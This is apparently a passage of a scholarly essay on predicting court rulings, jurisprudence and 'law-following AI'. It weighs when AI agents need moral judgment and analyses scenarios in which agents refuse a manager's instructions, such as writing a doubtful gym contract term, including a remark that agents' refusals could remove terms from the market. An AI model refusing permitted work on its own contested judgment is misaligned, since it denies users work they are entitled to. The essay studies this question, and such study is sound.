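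Federal judges predict how the state's highest court would rule now, and occasionally predict that it would depart from its own earlier decision (Clerkin 2021, *Predicated Predictions*). They also guess whether state courts would accept new kinds of claim or defence (Shaull 2020). They sometimes guess wrongly. In 1997, for example, the Missouri Supreme Court held that a federal appeals court had misread Missouri insurance law nine years earlier.

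Federal judges can sometimes ask a state's own court a question of state law instead of guessing the answer. According to the Federalist Society's *Certification of State Law Questions by Federal Courts*, 49 states and the District of Columbia allow this, though the state court may decline the question. An AI agent can't ask a court, and if it consults a lawyer, the lawyer will usually also be predicting what a court would decide.

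### Which causes of a ruling count

Stephen Sachs argued in a 2025 talk (Catholic University of America, *Erie and the Nature of Law transcript*) that no federal court really tries to predict everything that will affect a state court's decision. A federal judge who knows that the swing vote on the state's highest court is easily bribed is not allowed to use that in her prediction. A federal court in 1920s Chicago could not ask which party Al Capone preferred, although state judges who feared for their families might have taken his preference into account. Federal judges also don't ask whether the legislature is about to change the statute. Sachs concluded that courts are doing something other than predicting, and he thinks they should look for existing law instead.

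A defender of the predictive method must say which causes of a ruling a forecaster may use. The easiest rule is to leave out illegal influences, such as bribery, threats and perjury. An agent can apply this rule by looking up the relevant crimes. But many lawful influences also seem irrelevant to what the law is. A rich company can hire better lawyers, and a judge appointed by a Democratic president is somewhat more likely to vote for the liberal side. An agent could also lawfully publish a hundred persuasive articles in favour of its user's position before the trial.

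A stricter rule would let the forecaster use only legal reasons, but the schools disagree about which reasons those are. Suppose a judge is about to strike down a hospital's £150 charge for late visitors. She may be relying on a precedent, on her belief that the charge exploits worried families, or on her annoyance at having paid such a charge herself. Everyone would count the precedent as a legal reason and exclude the annoyance. Raz would say that her belief about exploitation helps to predict the law she is about to make but is not evidence of existing law. Dworkin would count the belief as a guide to existing law if it belongs to the best justification of consumer law, and a forecaster can't know whether it does without making her own moral judgment.

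If an agent forecasts how a randomly chosen honest judge would rule, one judge's parking ticket no longer affects the forecast, but any prejudice that most judges share still does. Whether to discount a shared prejudice is again a moral question. For an agent with ordinary tasks, a list of forbidden influences plus an average over judges may be good enough. This works because people have already agreed, by some means other than predicting courts, that those influences don't count.

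### How well anyone can forecast courts

Forecasters have had modest success. For the US Supreme Court's 2002 term, Theodore Ruger and colleagues built a statistical model that used six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from and what kind of party had brought it. The model predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, while legal experts, who could use everything they knew, predicted 59 per cent. The Court typically reverses about two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so a person who always guesses "reversed" will usually do better than those experts did.

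Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) extended the approach to cases from 1816 to 2015. Their model learned from earlier terms to predict the next one, and got 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 outcomes right. Over the last hundred years of that period, it beat a simple rule based on the Court's usual result by nearly 5 per cent. This was mostly a proper test of forecasting, although the database's coders identified each case's legal issue from the Court's opinion.

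Using information from after the decision is a much bigger problem in research that predicts decisions from text. Aletras and colleagues (2016) trained a program on 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights about inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life. Half had found a violation, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the program was right 79 per cent of the time on average. The section describing the facts was especially useful for prediction. But the court wrote that section when it knew, or could guess, the result, and may have stressed the facts that supported it. The researchers used the judgments in place of the parties' original submissions, which a real forecaster would have to use.

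Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) used a similar method to predict the same court's judgments, with an average accuracy of 75 per cent. Accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent when they trained the program on older cases and tested it on later ones. It was 65 per cent when they gave the program only the judges' surnames, which help a forecaster but have no bearing on anyone's rights. In 2023 Medvedeva and McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7 per cent actually predicted them.

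A fair test of a language model also needs cases decided after its training, because the model may have read about earlier rulings. In 2024 the American lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the briefs from 37 Supreme Court cases of that term and asked it to decide them. It reached the Court's result in 27. At the Court's typical reversal rate, always guessing "reversed" would be right in about 25 of 37 cases, so the model's lead could easily be luck.

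The results from 2025 are mixed. *AppealCase* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, pairs 10,000 civil judgments with the rulings on appeal. None of the 20 models tested reached an F1 score of 50 per cent at predicting reversals. F1 falls when a system misses reversals or predicts ones that didn't happen. It suits appeals because a system that always guessed "upheld" would often be right but would never identify a reversal.

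Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o with an experiment previously run on 31 American federal judges. The case was an appeal in a war crimes prosecution, and the versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges were swayed by sympathy for the defendant, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, even when prompted to act more like a human judge. Asking a model how it would decide a case is a poor way to find out what a judge will do.

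The evidence on jurors is more encouraging. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how people judge whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Human jurors give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars favour an approach based on cost and effectiveness. Language models showed the same tendency as jurors. The report also notes that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams. Models have kept improving since, and may well be better forecasters than those of 2024 and 2025. Exam grades can't establish that, because examiners reward good arguments, including ones that would lose in court, as good arguments often do.

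These figures also come from unusually hard cases. The Supreme Court mostly hears disputes that have divided lower courts, while an agent will mostly face questions such as whether it may open a stranger's email. It can forecast the answers to those with near certainty. For the rest, it needs calibration, meaning that when it gives rulings an 80 per cent chance, courts make those rulings about 80 per cent of the time.

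### Borrowed moral judgment

Suppose an agent forecasts court decisions perfectly. The hospital's manager asks it whether she can enforce the £150 charge, and it answers that a court would hold the charge unfair. If the judges would reach that result by thinking about fairness, the agent has reproduced their moral judgment without endorsing it. Its answer is roughly like a detached statement, except that it reports what judges will conclude rather than what follows from their outlook.

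Whether the agent did any moral reasoning depends on how it made the forecast. A program that counts words or surnames does none, but it is not much use when no court has considered the charge before. A better forecaster would have to ask what a judge would think about sick patients, anxious relatives and the hospital's need for parking spaces, and follow the judge's reasoning well enough to see where it leads. That is moral reasoning in the sense of discovery, even though the agent need not accept the conclusion.

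Borrowing courts' judgments isn't neutral either. If courts have tended to believe landlords over tenants, an accurate forecaster will advise tenants on that basis, and designers who chose to follow those courts can't claim to have no view about landlords. The designers also have to choose how much legal risk the agent may take. *Law-Following AI* accepts that an agent should sometimes do things that may turn out to be illegal. An agent could reasonably send a blunt marketing email that has a 20 per cent chance of being unlawful, but refuse to cut off a patient's medicine at the same odds. The difference depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which the forecast doesn't measure.

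### New cases, changing courts and judges who use forecasts

Courts sometimes change their minds, and forecasters can predict it. In 1940 the US Supreme Court allowed schools to make children salute the flag, even if their religion forbade it. Two years later, a lower federal court in West Virginia refused to follow that decision, partly because several justices had since indicated that they thought it was wrong. The Supreme Court agreed with the lower court in 1943 and overruled its 1940 decision. In *Predicting, Up and Down*, Avery uses this case, *Barnette*, as his example of a court predicting what a higher court will do.

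The Supreme Court has since told lower courts not to do this with its own decisions. In *Rodriguez de Quijas* (1989), it said they should follow a precedent that directly controls a case, even if later rulings have undermined its reasoning, and leave the overruling to the Supreme Court. Yet federal judges making an Erie guess may predict that a state court will overrule itself. So American law regulates when a judge may act on a forecast, which would make little sense if the law were simply the best forecast. An agent has to know which rule applies to it, and it can't assume that a precedent has stopped being law because it expects the precedent to be overruled.

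Where courts disagree, a forecast depends on which court will hear the case. Two federal appeals courts may read the same statute differently for years before the Supreme Court intervenes. An agent that does business across the country could face both readings. It could follow the stricter one everywhere, or forecast what the Supreme Court would eventually say. Its designers would have to choose between those policies on some basis other than forecasting.

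Prediction becomes circular when the court relies on it. Judge Newsom has already asked chatbots what words mean. If judges began asking a system how courts usually decide similar cases, and the system had learned from rulings by judges who had done the same, its forecasts would become more accurate because judges followed them. An early mistake could then last indefinitely without anyone ever having defended it. Avery lists "technological-legal lock-in" among the problems of legal prediction. Relying on forecasts in this way also revives Hart's first objection, because the judge would be deciding by predicting her own decision, and prediction works only if somebody decides for other reasons.

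Human judges can also gain power when many agents forecast their rulings. *Law-Following AI* describes how a single district judge could change the law for every law-following agent at once, and suggests that such disputes should first go to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. That would reduce the influence of one judge's eccentric views, though it would make the first ruling harder to forecast.

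### Definition, evidence or decision rule

Predictions of what courts will do don't define the law. People can sensibly say that a country's highest court misread a statute even if they predicted the mistake and know that nobody will correct it. If the prediction theory were true, the court couldn't make such a mistake, just as the scorer can't be wrong in a game Hart imagines, where the only rule is the scorer's discretion.

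A forecast of a court's decision is often good evidence of the law, because judges are trained to apply the law and usually try to. Its strength depends on the kind of case and on the theory of law. For a speed limit, all three schools can treat an expected conviction as strong evidence. For the hospital's charge, an expected ruling is evidence of existing law only if the law already contains an answer, as Dworkin and the inclusive positivists would say, and only as far as we trust the judges' moral judgment.

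Prediction is most defensible as a decision rule. *Law-Following AI* suggests in a footnote that people may be justified in using predictions when the law is uncertain, even if the prediction theory is false. A cautious agent could check the legal sources first, predict how an honest and fully informed court would rule where the sources leave doubt, and refuse when the risk is too high given the harm involved. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people need explanations. A manager whose agent refuses to send out the £150 demands will want to know what is wrong with them, and "a court would probably object" doesn't tell her what to change.

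## Whether an AI can follow the law without moral reasoning

An agent that explains to the hospital's manager what is wrong with the £150 charge will have to mention fairness. This is awkward for anyone who hoped an agent could take its limits from the law and leave questions of fairness to people. *Law-Following AI*, which makes the fullest case for such an agent, compares the law with the moral values a developer might build in instead.

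### Law compared with a developer's values

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems keep to constraints that people give them. They usually aim first at intent-alignment, which means that an agent reliably does what its user wants. That isn't enough when the user has criminal aims. Value-alignment adds moral constraints that the user cannot override and that the developer usually chooses. *Law-Following AI* uses the term "law-alignment" for adding legal constraints that the user cannot override.

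The article's example of the trouble with value-alignment is Google's Gemini, whose image generator caused a row in early 2024. Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse, but the system drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and refused to draw a white couple, although it drew couples of other races. Some critics concluded that alignment was a covert way of building a company's politics into its products. The article adds that studies have consistently found chatbots' stated political views to be closest to the centre-left, and that critics further to the left also have complaints.

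It gives several reasons for thinking that law would do better. Elected representatives make laws and independent courts review them, so in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. People broadly agree that law is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions, while ethics has no comparable list of sources. Legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims. People also find it easier to agree that a legal argument is bad than that a moral one is, and a court can settle the legal questions on which they still disagree.

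The article's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It argues that agents should obey foundational laws, such as the core of criminal law, but not necessarily every minor regulation. Its confident claims are mainly about agents that do government work. It acknowledges that law-alignment may not be enough by itself and that agents may also reason morally. It concludes only that researchers who want something beyond intent-alignment should work mainly on law.

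Some of these reasons are more secure than others. Positivists will welcome the reason about sources, since it amounts to saying that officials share a practice of treating certain materials as law. Dworkin would reply that people can agree on the materials and still disagree about what they require. The claim about legitimacy depends on the country, and *Law-Following AI* itself warns that agents which rigorously follow an autocracy's laws could become tools of repression. A developer who sells agents abroad therefore needs a moral view about which governments' laws deserve obedience. The law can't supply that view, but the need for it doesn't show that identifying the law takes moral judgment, because the view concerns whether to obey the law.

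### The objection

*The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that the proposal leaves open whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may find the nearest action the wording allows, even if it defeats the law's purpose. If a statute banned cancellation fees, for example, a gym's agent might charge the same fee under another name. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for, a task that "collapses back into value alignment".

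The objection has a more general form:

1. To follow the law, an agent must identify it.
2. Identifying the law sometimes requires moral judgment.
3. So a law-following agent needs moral reasoning.
4. So aligning an agent to law has no advantage over aligning it to values.

The first premise, that an agent must identify the law to follow it, has exceptions. A van with its speed limiter set to 20 miles per hour will never break the limit on a restricted road in Wales, though nothing in the van has identified the law. Designers could also give an agent a fixed list of forbidden actions, or make it keep well away from anything doubtful. But a fixed list covers only the cases its designers foresaw, which is one reason *Law-Following AI* doesn't rely on one. Caution fails when the law requires action. American prison officials violate the Eighth Amendment if they are deliberately indifferent to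 a prisoner's serious medical needs. An agent that runs a prison pharmacy can't avoid violations by doing nothing, because withholding medicine may violate the Amendment. It has to find out which needs are serious. So the first premise holds for any agent that does varied work.

Exclusive positivists deny the second premise, but this gives a designer less help than it seems to. Suppose no source settles whether a gym contract may bind members for nine months. On Raz's view, the clause is not yet legally unfair. An agent that refused only what existing law forbids would be free to use it, along with every other doubtful clause that no court had considered, and a court might later hold that the members never owed the money. Raz would not have recommended this, since he thought that moral reasons still apply where the law is unsettled. A designer who agrees with him has to give the agent some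 other basis for deciding such cases, and moral judgment is the obvious candidate. The objection therefore still applies, in a slightly different form, even if exclusive positivism is true.

Following the spirit of a law doesn't always require moral judgment, though, because a law's purpose is often on record. An agent could learn from a minister's speech that Parliament banned cancellation fees so that people could leave gyms without paying. It could then see, without judging whether that aim is good, that a renamed fee defeats it. It would need moral judgment only if the record didn't state a purpose or if two purposes conflicted.

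The third step is true in the sense that an agent needs some ability to reason about fairness to work out what "unfair" requires in a new case, unless it can ask a person or, as with prediction, borrow the reasoning of judges. The step is doubtful if it means that the agent must also act on its own moral views, which doesn't follow. Someone who translates a sermon has to understand the theology well enough to choose the right words, but she isn't preaching. Value-alignment is about which constraints may override the user's wishes, and an agent could be very good at moral reasoning even if only the law could override those wishes.

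The fourth step therefore needs more than the third. It would follow only if an agent that applied the law had to make moral judgments as numerous, as contested and as hard to correct as those of a value-aligned agent, and usually it would not. A gym's agent told to treat customers fairly would have to consider the gym's prices, its advertising and perhaps how much the owner earns. An agent that applies section 62 considers the terms of the contract and, as a rule, leaves a clearly stated price alone. Elected legislators chose the question that this agent must answer, and the constraints that separate a judge from Mr Beavis's friend narrow the answer.

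But the advantage shrinks when applying the law requires moral judgment. The word "unfair" has legitimacy because Parliament chose it. When no ruling covers a case, though, what the agent counts as unfair depends on its training, which the developer controlled. Someone who distrusted Google's idea of diversity has much the same reason to distrust its idea of unfairness.

Courts also correct only the mistakes that somebody brings to them. A gym owner whose agent refuses to write a term can't appeal against the refusal, and a member who receives a demand for £200 will often just pay it. Developers could reduce this problem by having agents record the open questions they decide and report them to a regulator. Without a measure like this, law-alignment has a large advantage over value-alignment where the law is settled and a much smaller one where it is open.

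### Three agents and one gym contract

Different theories of law would lead a designer to build different agents. Suppose the manager of an English gym chain tells an agent to write a new membership contract and email it to everyone who joins. Members must stay for nine months, and anyone who leaves early, even because of illness, owes the remaining fees at once. The High Court's 2011 decision on gym agreements concerned longer minimum membership periods. Suppose also that no court has ruled on a term like this one.

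A designer who accepts exclusive positivism would want an agent that detects when legal sources don't settle a question and then defers to someone. This agent would find section 62, compare the new term with the 2011 ruling, and report that neither the section nor the ruling settles the matter.

Building such a detector is harder than it sounds. Some terms are plainly unfair although no court has considered them, such as one that lets the gym keep charging members after it has closed down. On Raz's best reply about the unguarded saw, the law already covers a case like that, because practically everyone would apply the word "unfair" in the same way. The agent therefore needs some measure of agreement. It could ask several models and treat scattered answers as a sign that the law is open, much as He and colleagues measured disagreement about rules for chatbots. But models trained on much the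 same text may agree with one another and still differ from English consumers.

The agent also needs somebody to defer to. The manager has an interest in one of the answers. A lawyer would be better, but *Law-Following AI* points out that consulting one about every legal question would make the agent much less efficient. The designer could instead set a default, such as choosing the version that favours the consumer in doubtful cases. The agent could then follow the default without reasoning about fairness, because the designer would have made the moral choice in advance.

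Inclusive positivism suggests that an AI would need moral reasoning to identify the law in some jurisdictions but not in others. The AI would first ask whether the country's law makes the member's debt depend on fairness. English law does, so the AI would try to work out whether the term really is unfair, treating majority opinion as fallible evidence. If the chain opened a gym in a country that enforced whatever adults signed, the AI would only need to check the signature.

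The agent would therefore have to know which country's law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several possibilities, including the places where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. For a contract signed online, these could be in different countries. Whether the agent had to think about fairness at all might then depend on where a server was.

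An AI agent built on interpretivism would reason morally throughout. It would ask which principles best justify English consumer law as a whole and what they imply for a member who falls ill. It might conclude that the law protects the weaker party and that a contract tying members in is unfair unless it makes an exception for illness. It might also conclude that the 2011 ruling was a mistake.

In a 1968 essay on civil disobedience, Dworkin argued that when the law is doubtful, a person may follow his own considered view of it, even after a court has ruled the other way. He was thinking of people who risked prison by resisting the Vietnam draft. An agent that writes contracts for hundreds of gyms risks nothing, and it would repeat any mistake in every contract. A designer could accept Dworkin's theory and still make the agent treat rulings as final, because it is wrong to experiment with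 so many people's rights.

All three agents might first tell the manager that a court could well object to the clause about illness, and suggest that he remove it or ask a lawyer. They would differ if he told them to go ahead anyway. The exclusive positivist's agent could tell him that a court might later rule against the gym, but it could not say that the term was already unfair in law. Unless its designer had set a default, it would have no clear legal ground for refusing. The other two could refuse on the ground that the term is unfair and so does not bind the members, if they were confident enough of that.

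### How often an agent would need moral judgment

AI agents will mostly deal with clear rules. O'Keefe and colleagues call reasonableness standards pervasive in the law, but they don't count them. Counting words such as "reasonable" or "unfair" would not tell us much, because these words cause no difficulty where courts have ruled on similar facts or where nobody doubts the answer. It would be more useful to know what share of an agent's decisions depend on an evaluative question that no legal source has settled, but nobody seems to have measured this.

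The examples in *Law-Following AI* suggest that few of the worst things an agent could do require moral judgment to identify as illegal. In one, criminals use an agent to blackmail a 16-year-old with fabricated pictures until he hands over $90,000 in cryptocurrency. In another, a president has military agents kill an election rival by hacking his self-driving bus and steering it off a bridge. In a third, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a disrespectful prisoner, who permanently loses some of his sight. The article then imagines an AI agent in the warden's place. An agent would need no moral argument to see that these acts are illegal, so the objection does not weaken the main reason for wanting law-following agents.

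Even if only one decision in a thousand depended on an open evaluative question, AI agents making a million decisions a day would face a thousand such questions daily, far more than courts could hear.

The open questions will also be more common in some kinds of work than in others. *Law-Following AI* makes its firmest recommendations about government, and the US Constitution limits government in evaluative language, forbidding "unreasonable" searches and "cruel" punishments. Court rulings have clarified much of what these words mean. In the 1980s, the Supreme Court allowed police to look for marijuana from a plane over a fenced garden and from a helicopter over a greenhouse. An agent advising police about flying a small drone outside someone's bedroom window could start from those rulings, but it would then have to decide how much privacy a person can reasonably expect.

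Some scholars would replace the evaluative standard with something an agent can count. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a proposal under which an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same type of conduct. Comparing two accident rates requires no moral view, but someone would still have to decide what counts as the same type of conduct and whether a broken wrist should be weighted as heavily as a death. The test also depends on a system's record, so it doesn't help a delivery robot decide whether it is reasonable to cross the road now.

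### Legal theory in AI research

Kolt, O'Keefe and colleagues survey the growing research on using law to align AI systems. They draw on Hart, Dworkin and Raz without choosing between them, because they want people with different theories of law to support the same research. They say a designer has to choose, among other things, a method of interpretation, which could be textualist or originalist or could instead look to purpose or intention.

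This neutrality is sensible for a survey, but anyone building an agent has to choose a method of interpretation. The method partly determines what the law requires, so a designer who picks textualism has taken a side. Dworkin would deny that designers are free to choose, since on his theory a method can be wrong.

The survey also describes legal alignment as a "lower bound" to which developers can add other constraints. This works for laws that forbid things, but it works badly for a law that requires something wicked. The Fugitive Slave Act, for example, required federal marshals to help return people to slavery. An agent doing a marshal's job could not have obeyed that law while also following a moral constraint against returning people to slavery.

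Kolt and colleagues think AI systems can't yet do the reasoning Dworkin asks of judges, though they expect this to change. They don't report testing this claim, and a test would be hard to design because skilled lawyers disagree about which answers are correct.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo compares Dworkin's judge with Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. Developers write down principles, a model criticises and ranks answers by them, and further training makes highly ranked answers more likely. Caputo likens a model's training data to precedent. When the data makes several answers likely, alignment steers the model towards one that is helpful or fair, much as a judge turns to justice when precedent leaves her a choice.

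The likeness to Dworkin's Hercules is only partial. Hercules looks for the principles that best justify the record he has inherited, and he owes that record some respect because a political community made it, whereas nobody owes respect to a racist forum post in a model's training data. Anthropic's principles come from outside the data and are partly meant to suppress outputs that the data makes likely. In one respect the list of principles resembles a source in Raz's sense, since anyone can look up what is on it without judging whether it is good. But the question of moral judgment returns when a model has to apply a principle that contains a word like "fair".

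*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) draws on Hart and Sunstein to address that difficulty. Caputo observes that developers who give a model a principle such as "good for humanity" leave the model to interpret it, even if the public chose the principle by vote. Courts give vague rules content by deciding cases, and Caputo suggests that the public could do something similar. A language model would generate examples of a principle in use, and the person who picked the principle would mark the ones that match what she meant. Researchers could then look for cases where people who picked different principles agreed on the result, as Sunstein thinks judges often do.

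If this worked, it would turn many moral questions into social facts before an agent faced them. The agent could look up what people had said about a similar case, as a lawyer looks up a ruling. Caputo has not tested the idea and acknowledges that a model may generate mostly typical examples and miss the disputed ones, which are the ones that matter. Some questions will also be new, however many examples people have marked.

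### Moral judgment as a barrier to machines

Other scholars have hoped that the need for moral judgment would keep machines from interpreting the law. In *Law Without Mind*, Davis (2018) expected computers to become better than lawyers at predicting rulings. He thought the "ultimate bulwark" against handing legal interpretation to them might be recognising that saying what the law is takes moral judgment. He named his imaginary program Hercules, after Dworkin's judge.

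Davis thinks the right theory of law depends on why someone is asking what the law is, and that positivism is right for a person who wants to describe the law or predict how others will read it. A person who looks to the law for moral guidance will often find it too indeterminate to follow, and then has to use moral judgment to choose between its possible meanings. For example, a driverless car may have to either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve off a cliff and kill its passenger. A lawyer doesn't need moral judgment if she tells the manufacturer only what it might have to pay, but she does if she believes that she and her client have a moral duty to obey the law.

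On Davis's theory, an agent that follows the law needs moral judgment because it is supposed to treat the law as binding, while a "henchman" that obeys only when disobedience would harm its user too much needs only predictions. Raz could reply that a person who chooses between possible meanings on moral grounds is deciding what to do where the law gives no answer, not finding out what the law is. That reply would preserve positivism, but the agent would still have to choose between the possible meanings.

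Davis also accepts that his barrier lasts only until computers can make moral judgments. Language models now readily answer moral questions, whether or not their answers are good. Anyone who wants to keep the barrier has to argue that a machine's moral judgments shouldn't count, even when they match a thoughtful person's.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law that AI systems write could have the legitimacy of law that people make, even if the systems copied human legal reasoning perfectly. He examines the argument that law relies on first-person moral judgment, which a machine may lack. This is a serious worry when judges let a chatbot draft their rulings. It applies less directly to an agent that declines to write the gym's term, because the agent's opinion binds nobody. But if most gyms' agents declined to write the term, it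 would disappear from the market without any court having considered it.

### Language models in the judge's seat

The best-known experiments on how language models decide cases tested obedience to law more than moral judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) note that GPT-4o followed precedent in a war crimes appeal, as did students who had decided the same case, whereas federal judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one who applies the legal materials and ignores everything else.

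In a later experiment by the same researchers, GPT-5 had to decide which state's law governed a dispute. It gave the legally correct answer every time, while the federal judges who had decided the same case did so about half the time. GPT-5 was correct whether the law took the form of a precise rule or a looser standard. The standard is the more interesting test for a law-following agent, but applying it meant weighing the connections between the dispute and each state, which a model can do without a view about fairness.

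In these experiments the model had a precedent or a rule to follow, and nobody tested whether it could tell when it had none. A model that confidently applies a weak precedent to the gym's nine-month term would look just as formalist as one that applies a strong precedent correctly. The results therefore don't show that the exclusive positivist's agent is nearly ready. The war crimes experiment also doesn't show that the judges were better at moral reasoning, since a judge who favours a defendant because he seems likeable may be making a moral mistake.

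Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judges rather than try to replicate them. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that a model's legal analysis can appear neutral, and they compare this appearance to the old formalist hope, which they trace back at least to Bentham, of removing human subjectivity from judging. A judge who asks a model whether a contract term is unfair may receive a fluent paragraph with citations and not notice that the answer depends on a choice between protecting consumers and holding people to their bargains.

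### What developers tell their models

Developers have mixed law and morality in their instructions to their models. According to *Law-Following AI*, the version of OpenAI's Model Spec current in 2025 required models to "comply with applicable laws" and not to engage in illegal activity, which included both producing illegal content and taking illegal actions. In its early constitution for Claude, Anthropic asked for the response least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". That principle went beyond the law, since a salesman can manipulate a customer without breaking any law. Anthropic's much longer constitution, published in January 2026, lists the rule of law among the things for Claude to weigh, along with privacy, creativity and the welfare of animals.

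*Law-Following AI* found it unclear how well either company's systems follow the law, or whether they reason about their legal obligations at all. The difference between the documents would still matter to the gym's manager. A model that complies with applicable laws has to apply section 62 and decide whether the nine-month term is unfair. If it refuses, the manager can argue from the section and the cases that the model has misapplied them. A model that weighs fairness as one value among many can object without settling whether the term is unlawful, and a manager who disagrees with its idea of fairness has no statute or ruling to cite against it.
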